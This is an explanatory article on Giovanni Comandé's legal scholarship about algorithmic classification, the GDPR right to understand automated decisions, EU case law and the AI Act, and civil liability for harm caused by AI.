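# Giovanni Comandé on AI liability, algorithmic discrimination and regulation

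## Comandé's career and his account of classification and discrimination by algorithms

Giovanni Comandé is an Italian lawyer and full professor of comparative private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. This field compares the rules that different countries apply between private parties, such as those on contracts and compensation for injury. Since the mid-2010s he has written largely about how companies use data and algorithms to sort people, what those people are entitled to find out about it, and who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

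Comandé came to the study of algorithms from accident law. His CV, published by Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, lists a law degree from Pisa in 1992, a master's at Harvard in 1994–95 with a paper on non-pecuniary losses (harms such as pain, which have no market price), and a doctorate in 1996. In the 1990s he wrote about the tables Italian courts use to set compensation for injuries. In 1996 he joined the European Group on Tort Law, whose scholars drafted common European principles of liability. He also worked on data protection early in his career. He published on the automated processing of personal data in 1993 and sat from 2001 to 2003 on the government committee that drafted Italy's consolidated privacy statute. He founded LIDER-Lab, Sant'Anna's international and comparative law laboratory, directed it from 2004 to 2024, and remains a professor at Sant'Anna.

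Some legal terms recur throughout his work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable individual. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, spending or behaviour. The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Civil liability is the duty under private law to compensate someone for harm. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than others in a comparable situation because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate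 and necessary means.

### The classifying society

In *Regulating Algorithms' Regulation?*, Comandé (2017) describes a "classifying society", which treats people according to the data models they match, whether or not anyone knows who they are. He notes that the verb "classify" used to apply to things, such as library books. Companies and governments now classify people, and may label someone a possible terrorist, a poor credit risk, a breast cancer patient or an expectant mother. The label may be false, and the person may never hear of it. For example, an affluent person who prefers to live in a poor neighbourhood can be labelled a bad risk.

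Shopkeepers have always judged customers by their clothes, but Comandé argues that classifying customers has become cheaper, faster and more pervasive. His favourite example is that Apple users see higher prices because a model classifies them as richer. His evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. He relies on a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* story that the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users to more expensive hotels, which is milder than charging them more for the same room.

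Comandé's more original claim is that companies can classify and target people without identifying them. A company collects data from people and their devices, enriches them with data from elsewhere, masks or removes the names, and trains a model on the result. It then needs only a few characteristics to classify a new visitor, because the model already contains the statistical information. A name would add little and would create legal duties, so the company targets a cluster of data tied to a phone or a group of devices. Comandé calls such clusters "anonymities" and argues that data protection law does not apply to them because it depends on there being an identifiable person. In his account, the usual technical safeguards do not solve the problem either, because they hinder identification, which the company does not need. Under k-anonymity, for example, each record looks the same as at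 least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone.

Comandé defines several terms based on "classify". The question of what is "classifiable" concerns the legal and ethical limits of classification. To "misclassify" is to produce a false positive or a false negative, and he stresses that such errors can strengthen the system because the company uses them to refine the model. "Overclassifying" is excessive sorting, and "pre-classifying" is sorting people in anticipation of what they will do. Both can narrow people's choices before they have made any. Comandé therefore distinguishes the classifying society from surveillance. Surveillance may deter people from meeting and organising, whereas classification, he argues, pressures them to conform in their ordinary private dealings, because the model already shapes what they see and can buy. He presents this as a risk and does not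 measure the effect.

### The driver in the red-light area

Comandé illustrates the argument with an invented case. Someone drives through an area of street prostitution every week at night, for reasons unrelated to sex. Because traffic there is stop-and-go, the car moves like a client's. The driver's phone reveals its location. When the phone next connects to the web, advertisers recognise it by the identification number of a component, such as the Wi-Fi or Bluetooth antenna, and its movements fit their model of a sex addict. They then show the driver adverts for pornography, dating sites, sexual enhancement drugs and remedies for sexually transmitted diseases.

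Nobody in this chain has looked up who owns the car or pays the phone bill. Even the driver's sex can be inferred from a proxy, such as a pink phone cover. Several devices together reveal more than a single device does. A phone and a laptop that are in the same place every night indicate a home, and a change in how someone uses them there suggests a partner or child.

The driver will have trouble discovering what happened because he sees the adverts but not the label that produced them. Comandé compares this with a police officer who notices the same car every week and stops it. The stop is a small nuisance, but the driver can explain himself and may clear up the mistake, whereas he has no such conversation with an advertiser.

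Proof is even harder, because the driver would have to show that a model exists, that it put his phone in this class, and that the class led to the adverts, while the company may protect both the model and the inference as trade secrets. Claiming an invasion of privacy is also awkward when nobody knew who he was. Comandé uses the American scholar Ryan Calo's definition of objective privacy harm as the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. But the company will dispute that the information was about a person at all.

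Deleting cookies or clearing the cache does not remove the label if it is attached to the device. The driver's search results stay skewed, and he hesitates to open a browser in front of his wife or children. Any correction the company makes to its model comes too late to help him.

The company mistook a correlation for an explanation. Data mining finds patterns in old data and applies them to new data without explaining either. Comandé argues that when people can read a model's rules, an analyst can go back and look for causes, estimate the rate of false positives and remove the stigma from the devices. When a model weighs thousands of variables, nobody can give a meaningful reason for a result. Human review is risky too, because a reviewer can add a bias as easily as remove one.

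He returned to this theme in a 2018 article, *The Rotting Meat Error: From Galileo to Aristotle in Data Mining?* The title seems to allude to the old belief that rotting meat breeds flies. The Italian physician Francesco Redi refuted that belief in the 1660s by covering some jars of meat and leaving others open. Mining existing records involves no such intervention. This objection has limits, though, because a predictive signal can be useful before anyone can explain it. For example, Comandé cited a study in 2017 that looked for early signs of pancreatic cancer in web searches. How much explanation to demand should depend on how the prediction will be used.

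Comandé and the data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri also tried to make the problem of inference more exact in the field of health. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Sensitive-by-distance*, start from "quantified self" apps, with which people log their bodies and habits. They reject a fixed line between health data and other data and propose two variables. Intrinsic sensitiveness is static and depends on the kind of data. Computational distance is dynamic and measures how far the data are from pure health data, given the computing capacity available to bridge the gap. That capacity depends partly on general conditions (the state of data retrieval technology, the other data available to combine, and the legal limits on processing) and partly on the particular company's money, staff and further data. A record of daily steps might therefore be close to health data for an insurer that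 also holds pharmacy receipts, but far from it for a shop that sells trainers.

### Four remedies

Comandé proposes four remedies together, without prioritising any. One is to reinterpret existing law. Lawyers treat data protection, consumer protection, competition, contract and tort separately, and he would have them read all of these with privacy as the common frame. If an app won't start until the user gives it access to everything on the phone, the terms may be unfair, or the practice anticompetitive, even though the user clicked "accept". He cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year, so the click is weak evidence of informed consent. Later case law supports this approach. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, allowed Germany's competition authority to consider breaches of the GDPR in its case against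 Meta for abusing its market power.

Another remedy is technology for users. The law requires companies to disclose a great deal and does not let them shorten it, but users could run software that filters and compares the disclosures. They could also keep their data under their own control and license access to it, or pool their experiences to reverse-engineer an algorithm. Comandé acknowledges that companies would have to opt in, and he does not expect the market for data to change unless authorities strictly enforce the principle that a service may collect only the data it needs.

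Comandé's third proposal, some form of property protection for the data that individuals generate, is the most contested. He reasons that since companies guard their models as trade secrets, individuals might hold their anonymities as trade secrets too and bargain with them. Critics of property in data, including the American scholar Julie Cohen, reply that ownership makes data easier to sell, and that people short of money or information will sell cheaply. In 2017 the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to treating personal data as a commodity at all, arguing that their protection is a fundamental right.

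The trade secret model also fits badly. EU law protects a secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it allows others to discover the same information independently. A phone broadcasts its signals by default, and a company that infers a habit from them has arguably made an independent discovery. Even if the driver withheld his own data, he could still match a model that a company had trained on other people's data.

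The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, nonetheless comes close to Comandé's aim without calling the data property. Under the Act, a company that holds non-personal data from a connected product may use them only under a contract with the user. This rule covers data about things, which was his concern, although a standard contract that users don't read could satisfy it.

His last remedy is to build ethical principles into the design of algorithms. Programmers could adopt these principles as rules of their profession, in principle without their employers' approval. He does not say what happens to a programmer whose employer disagrees.

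### Whether the GDPR already covers the driver

Comandé wrote before the GDPR applied, and he thought it might legitimise the classifying society. On the regulation's text alone, his own example of a weekly track fits that view poorly. The definition of personal data, which he quotes, lists location data and online identifiers among the means of identifying someone, and the preamble adds "singling out". A weekly track reveals a good deal about its owner. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in place and time could single out 95% of them.

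He also overstates the case when he calls pseudonymised data the key to bypassing data protection entirely. The link to a name in such data is kept in a separate file, and the GDPR treats the data as personal for anyone who can reasonably restore that link.

The Court of Justice has mostly read the definition of personal data broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examination script, it held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Adverts aimed at one phone would seem to qualify by their effect. *IAB Europe* (2024) concerned a string of characters that records a user's consent choices for advertisers. The court held that the string is personal data if someone can use reasonable means to link it to an identifier such as the device's IP address, even if the trade body responsible for the standard would need outside help to do so.

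The September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* points partly the other way. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, labelled with code numbers. The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that lacks reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. A firm that buys clusters without the key linking them to individuals may therefore fall outside the GDPR, which is roughly the gap Comandé feared. That is harder to argue if the firm repeatedly uses the clusters to reach a particular phone.

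The rulings on inferred data help the driver more. The GDPR forbids processing data on health, sex life and some other matters unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *OT* (2022) the Court extended this to data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as the published name of an official's partner, which can disclose the official's sexual orientation. In the Meta case of 2023 it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The rule therefore covers a false label of sex addiction on an identifiable person's phone. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even where it is only probable that the buyer will take them. The EU's Digital Services Act now also bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with these categories of data.

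These judgments reach much the same result as Malgieri and Comandé, but with a cruder test. The Court asks only whether the data can reveal something sensitive. With enough computing power almost any data can, and a measure of distance would let judges avoid treating almost all data as sensitive. But it would also make a company's duties depend on its budget and its other databases, which the person affected cannot check.

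So the claim that data protection fails altogether is too strong, at least for devices that a company follows over time. It holds better for a website that reads the type of computer from a single visit, adjusts what it shows and keeps nothing. It is strongest when it concerns what people know. The driver may object to direct marketing at any time and may demand access to his data, but first he has to suspect something. Comandé's own answer, a right to information that people can understand, is part of his work on legibility. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, put the burden on the company instead. Before making high-risk inferences, it would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.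 Having to justify "slow driving at night" as a sign of sex addiction might well lead a company to drop that inference.

### Groups that exist only in a model

Comandé worries less about discrimination on forbidden grounds than about what he calls "arbitrariness-by-algorithm", worse treatment because of a passing mood or a route through a neighbourhood. EU discrimination law covers some of this treatment, when the trait used is a proxy for a protected one. If a shop guesses a customer's sex from a pink phone cover and raises the price, she can complain of sex discrimination. An affluent resident of a poor neighbourhood may also have a claim if the neighbourhood is a proxy for ethnic origin. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. The EU Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination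 because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

Without such a link, the law mostly does not apply. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said he had lost his job because of his weight. The judges refused to add obesity to the protected grounds, though they accepted that it may amount to a disability. Mac users and slow drivers have an even weaker claim to protection. The law also covers the protected grounds unevenly. The EU directives protect religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work, and the directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes advertising content.

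Indirect discrimination is also hard to prove, because it requires a comparison between groups and a person classified by a model cannot see how it classified others. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but it allowed national judges to count the employer's refusal to tell her in her favour.

An older article by Comandé, from 2010, suggests another approach. It concerns discrimination and "reasonable accommodation", the duty to adjust a general rule for one person unless the burden is too great. In the title he calls it a "(non) zero sum game", one in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. According to *Reasonable Accommodation for Religious Minorities* (2010), the concept emerged in the United States and Canada to handle religious diversity and then spread to disability. American law has had it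 since 1972, as *What's in a Name?* (2020) recounts, while the European framework still reserves it for people with disabilities.

If such a duty applied to scoring models, claimants would not have to compare groups. They would only have to show that the general rule fits them badly and that an exception would impose little burden. The duty would most help people whom a model has misclassified, provided they know about the error, and EU law would have to extend it well beyond disability.

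### The AI Act's rules on biased data

Under the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

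A provider needs to know who belongs to an ethnic group to look for bias against it, so the Act exceptionally allows the use of sensitive data for this purpose. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it after correcting the bias. In 2017, Comandé quoted a related warning that technical anonymity by itself does not remove bias.

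These rules give his anonymities little protection. Commercial adverts and hotel prices are generally not high-risk uses, and a provider who tests for unlawful discrimination will test for the groups that the law lists. The Act's ban on social scoring is closer to his subject. It forbids evaluating or classifying people over time by their behaviour or characteristics where this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers private companies and has applied since February 2025.

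The duties on biased data have yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission had also proposed, in its draft of the amendment, to let developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

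## The right to understand automated decisions under EU data protection law

People can hardly contest an automated decision if they don't know how it was made. When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, lawyers disagreed about how much it entitles people to know. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) described a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and thought widely used techniques might need a complete overhaul.

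The dispute concerns a few provisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people about automated decisions around the time they obtain the data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Under all three, companies must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions an explanation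 of the decision reached.

### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) answered that the regulation contains only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. For example, a credit agency explains its system by listing the types of data it uses and saying what the score is for, and explains a decision by telling an applicant which of her data counted and how much.

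They argue that Article 22 leaves explanation out of its list of safeguards. Recital 71 includes it, but a recital helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a rule. They think the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text and the negotiators left it in the preamble. In their view, Articles 13 and 14 don't provide the right either, because the notice those articles require is given before there is a decision to explain.

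Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues, because people can ask for access at any time, including after a refusal. They argue that it repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They also point to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already gave access to the "logic involved" and which most countries read narrowly. In France and Britain, companies had to name the factors they considered but not the exact weights. German courts let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its formula secret. This historical evidence is stronger than the argument from wording, because the same words can require more disclosure after a decision, when there is more to tell. Wachter and colleagues conceded that a court might one day read Article 15 this way, though they thought it unlikely.

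Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They would judge the information by what it lets people do, which should at least include exercising their rights. Someone who knows only that a lender considers income and address has little basis for contesting a decision. Selbst and Powles also doubt that the system and the decision can be separated so neatly, because anyone who knows exactly how a model works and what data went in can work out the result. Wachter and colleagues accept this for simple models whose workings are fully disclosed. The same is true in principle of a model with thousands of variables, but that is of little use to the applicant.

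### Malgieri and Comandé's answer

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) proposed a different standard, legibility, which requires that the people affected by an automated decision can both see and understand how it works. Publishing source code makes a system transparent but helps few people understand it, and a simple leaflet may leave out important information. The Sant'Anna School, Comandé's university, calls the intended result "legibility-by-design" in its summary *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, meaning that people can understand an algorithm's functioning and impact for themselves. Malgieri and Comandé expect companies to benefit too, because they can audit their models and correct unknown biases while preparing the information.

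Transparency and comprehensibility can conflict, however. According to the article itself, a machine-learning model may be unintelligible even to the company that runs it. Engineers often describe such a model with something simpler that imitates it, such as a short rule. In *How should an explanation be?*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) measure the "fidelity" of such an explanation by how often it gives the same result as the model, and note that the match is never perfect. A rule with three conditions is easier to read than one with thirty, but it will usually match the model less often. The match may also be worse for one sex or age group than for another, which makes the explanation a source of bias.

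### Which decisions count

Wachter and colleagues feared that even a nominal human role would take a decision outside Article 22, because it would no longer be "solely" automated. Malgieri and Comandé argue that a decision is still solely automated when human involvement is only token, as when an employee signs whatever the system recommends. Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, had read the 1995 directive similarly.

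The drafting history counts against a broad reading of Article 22, because Parliament proposed "solely or predominantly" and the final text kept only "solely". But this objection is weaker when a person merely approves an automated decision than when a person partly shapes it. Proof is the greater problem, since a rejected applicant cannot see whether an employee studied the file for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. The EU's data protection guidelines on Article 22 took much the same view as Malgieri and Comandé. They said that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

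In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered a related way around Article 22. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weighting secret and argued that the decision was the lender's. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because the duty to disclose would fall only on the lender, which does not have the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. In *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, Cotogni (2024) contrasts this with the 1995 directive, under which people had to exercise the right themselves.

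The ruling helps Malgieri and Comandé's argument, since having a human at the end of the process is no longer enough to take it outside the rule on automated decisions. But the Court reached this result by treating the agency's scoring as the decision, and it did not say how much a human reviewer must contribute. A lender whose staff weigh the score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant may well fall outside the rule.

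Malgieri and Comandé also read "similarly significant" effects broadly, to include price discrimination and marketing that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. But "similarly" compares the effect with a legal one, and Recital 71 gives more serious examples, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A broad reading would also restrict these practices, not just entitle people to information about them, because Article 22 is a prohibition. A shop would need explicit consent or another exception to adjust its prices automatically. Under the authorities' guidelines, most targeted advertising falls outside Article 22, but adverts that exploit known weaknesses may fall within it, as may prices so high that they effectively prevent someone from buying.

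Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, doubted that this right would affect profiling much in practice. A narrower rule, introduced in a 2019 reform of EU consumer law, requires traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but not to explain how.

### What companies must disclose

Malgieri and Comandé interpret "meaningful information" as covering both an algorithm's architecture and its implementation. Architecture is how the model is built and how it turns data into a result. Implementation is how the company uses the model, for what purpose and with what consequences. The distinction matters because one firm can use a credit score to decide whether someone gets a mortgage, while another uses the same score only to decide how soon they must pay an invoice.

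Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the authorities' guidelines ask for information on the categories of data, their relevance and how a profile is built, rather than an explanation of a particular decision. They prefer to tell people what would have changed the outcome, for instance that a loan refused at an income of £30,000 would have been approved at £45,000. An applicant can use this without understanding the model, but it reveals little about whether the model is fair. Many such statements are usually possible, so the company can choose a convenient one.

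Malgieri and Comandé accept that trade secrecy may limit access but argue that EU law generally favours data protection over trade secrets. The GDPR's preamble gives them some support, since it says that protecting secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information. Companies can reply that EU law also protects their property and freedom to do business as fundamental rights, and that applicants who know the exact weights can game the score.

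Malgieri and Comandé use these premises to derive a "legibility test", which companies should carry out to check that they meet their duty to inform. The test covers both architecture and implementation. A lender would have to ask whether an ordinary applicant could understand where the data come from and how the model uses them, as well as what the lender does with the score, whether staff can depart from it and how it affects applicants. The test's weakness is that the company assesses itself. Testing the information on real applicants would be a better check than asking the company's lawyers whether it is clear.

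### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. It had not interpreted the phrase in *SCHUFA*, as AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, noted. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this assessment. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025), the company relied on an Austrian provision that excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The customer won before the data protection authority and a federal court, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute reached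 the Court of Justice.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible and let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Providing a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual approach. The Court reasoned, as Selbst and Powles had, that people need the information to contest the decision.

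If a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides what the person may see. A national rule that always denies access to trade secrets is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Wachter and colleagues had thought this reading of Article 15 unlikely. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the Court "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation. "Arguably" seems too cautious, because the Court itself spoke of a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. Camões, a commentator at the Lisbon Public Law Research Centre, writes that scholars who denied the right can no longer ignore the judgment.

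The Court's ruling supports Malgieri and Comandé's central point, that disclosure must be understandable to the person affected, but gives them less on implementation. The Court required an account of how the company used this customer's data, but not of the model's commercial purposes or its effects on others. It also gave data protection no general priority over trade secrets. The customer may still get only a partial answer, but someone other than the company now decides how much to disclose. The Court did not have to rule on token human involvement, price discrimination or manipulative marketing. The case treated a decision about a €10 phone contract as an automated decision, but nobody had asked the judges whether its effect was significant enough to qualify.

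### Whether explanations help

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn that a right to an explanation may offer only the illusion of a remedy, which they call a "transparency fallacy". Because individual rights burden people who have little time or expertise, they would put more effort into impact assessments, outside scrutiny of models and agencies that act on users' behalf.

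Some evidence supports them. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several machine-generated explanations of a credit decision and questioned them about the GDPR. One method lists how much each factor raised or lowered the score, and others give a rule or an alternative set of facts that would have changed the result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Laypeople would presumably find them no easier to understand, although the study tested particular methods and a good caseworker might explain the same refusal well.

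A further problem, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out, is that the company usually chooses both the model and the way of explaining it, and wants to defend its decision. Different methods can explain the same result differently, and the applicant cannot tell which explanation is right. This is a serious objection to relying on the legibility test alone. It is weaker against the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where an authority or court can look behind the explanation, at least when the company claims secrecy. Even a poor explanation may reveal an obvious error, such as someone else's unpaid debt on the applicant's file.

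### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 86 of the AI Act adds an express right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human reviews it thoughtfully. The right generally doesn't cover adverts or hotel prices. Camões warns of gaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, since some automated decisions don't involve high-risk AI and some high-risk systems don't make automated decisions in the GDPR's sense.

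Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it arguably already applies. However, it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the duties for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, so it is safer to assume that Article 86 applies from that date.

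The amendment left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged, but a separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would rewrite it. The new version would list the conditions under which companies may take automated decisions, replacing the right not to be subject to them. A company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Companies could then justify such decisions more easily but would still have to explain them. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could lead to disputes over requests from customers who want an explanation in order to sue.

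### Legibility and consent

In a 2022 article on algorithmic legibility in the Italian journal *Danno e responsabilità*, Comandé applied the idea to consent. The article comments on recent decisions about personal data. The main one on consent is order no. 14381 of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, of May 25, 2021. An association called Mevaluate had planned a web platform to calculate reputation scores for people and companies. Italy's data protection authority banned it, a court in Rome partly annulled the ban, and the authority appealed.

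The Court of Cassation sided with the authority. Users had agreed to the scoring, but their consent was not informed if they could not know how the algorithm worked and what it took into account. Paolucci (2021) stresses that the judges dealt with the algorithm's opacity through the ordinary requirement that consent be informed. The case fell under Italy's 2003 privacy code, which Comandé had helped to draft and which required consent to a clearly identified use of data. Di Martino (2024) concludes that the consent must extend to the algorithm's logic. When the case returned in 2023, the Court of Cassation was less strict and ruled for the association. It held that people must be able to know the procedure that leads to the score but need not be able to follow its mathematics.

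Consent is a stronger basis for legibility than the disputed right to explanation was in 2017. People have to understand the system before they agree to it, and even Wachter and colleagues accept that the GDPR requires general information beforehand. But understanding the system doesn't make consent free. If employers and landlords started to ask for reputation scores, someone who understood the algorithm perfectly might still have to accept it to get a job or a flat.

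## Who should pay for harm caused by AI

Someone who fully understands an automated decision may still lose money or be injured because of it. Civil liability law, the field in which Comandé started, determines whether anyone has to compensate them. European legal systems mostly use a mix of fault liability, strict liability and product liability.

Under fault liability, victims must prove that someone acted carelessly or meant harm, and that this caused their loss. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness and usually falls on whoever runs something dangerous. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, give the example of nineteenth-century steam trains, whose sparks threatened fields and forests. Legislators made railways pay for such damage even if the crew had done nothing wrong.

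Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. Under the EU directive of 1985, the victim needn't show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Lohsse and colleagues describe a "smart" irrigation pump that takes readings from sensors in the field and uses AI in the cloud to choose which plants to water and when to buy water. If the crop withers, the cause could be the pump, a sensor, the software, the internet connection or a setting the farmer chose. The farmer may not be able to tell which, and each supplier can blame the others. Mozilla's *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain* (2025) calls this the "problem of many hands".

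Fault is hard to prove because it concerns what a person did. If nobody can explain why the software withheld water, the farmer can't easily trace the failure to a programmer's careless choice. Buiten (2022) points out that AI also moves control from users to producers and makes errors harder to foresee.

Proving a defect is difficult because the 1985 directive focuses mainly on the moment of sale. A producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist then, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences help a producer more if its system learns or receives updates after the sale. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

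It is also unclear what an algorithm should be compared with when deciding whether it is defective. In a chapter of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), the French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti considers comparing it with a reasonable human, with another algorithm in the same situation, or with another algorithm's overall record. Each comparison gives a different result. A delivery robot might have half as many accidents as human riders and still hit someone whom any rider would have seen. If the standard is the best algorithm on the market, all the others look defective.

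Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish several ways the law can fail when AI causes harm. Sometimes nobody is liable, or the wrong person is, such as the human who happened to be nearest. When several actors or legal regimes are involved, those responsible may escape liability.

Lohsse and colleagues argue that a self-learning system's unpredictability should not excuse its operator from liability, because the operator chose to keep running the system and benefited from it.

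### Comandé's layered liability

Comandé's answer combines civil liability with accountability, the duty to take measures to prevent harm and be able to show that one has done so. He set it out in an Italian chapter in 2018, and in an Italian article and an English chapter in 2019. Italian uses one word, *responsabilità*, for both ideas, so his Italian titles borrow the English word "accountability". The 2019 article places AI between "liability" and "accountability".

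In English, accountability and liability have distinct meanings. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), accountable parties step forward to answer for what happened, and liable parties to compensate the victims. Accountability under the GDPR starts earlier, because a company must follow the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does, whether or not anyone has complained.

In *Multilayered (Accountable) Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Comandé (2019) calls his theory "accountable multilevel liability". He begins with automation, autonomy and unpredictable behaviour, and describes the debate on self-driving cars as "an example of an insufficient path". Cars are an unusually easy case because they have registered owners and compulsory insurance, which a scoring model or a network of sensors lacks. Comandé then bases layered liability on accountability and uses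 them together to select liability regimes for AI.

According to the chapter's published outline, Comandé wants a way of choosing between regimes based on accountability, rather than one new rule for all AI. The outline does not list the layers or specify whom each one binds and when.

Italian law already contained a small version of this combination. Article 2050 of the Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity pay for it, unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. Italy's 2003 privacy code applied this rule to the processing of personal data, and Comandé's CV at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists a 2007 commentary on that provision. The victim did not have to reconstruct what the company had done. The company could defend itself if it had taken precautions and kept records, but without records it would probably lose.

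Others have since proposed something similar. Maestri and Mognato, in *Dalla colpa al codice* ("From fault to code"), want liability to regulate behaviour before harm occurs as well as provide a remedy afterwards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) recommends that American courts trace the chain of design decisions behind a system, assess each actor's responsibility at each layer and divide liability accordingly. This approach starts from harm that has already occurred, while Comandé's emphasis on accountability would add duties that exist even if no accident happens.

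### Precaution, insurance and proportional liability

Comandé's interest in prevention is much older than his work on AI. In 1996 he published a comment on another scholar's essay, with a title that means "from compensation to the prevention of harm". Between 2003 and 2005 he coordinated a national project on insurance and a precautionary approach to managing risk, and he edited books on the subject in 2006 and 2009. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is.

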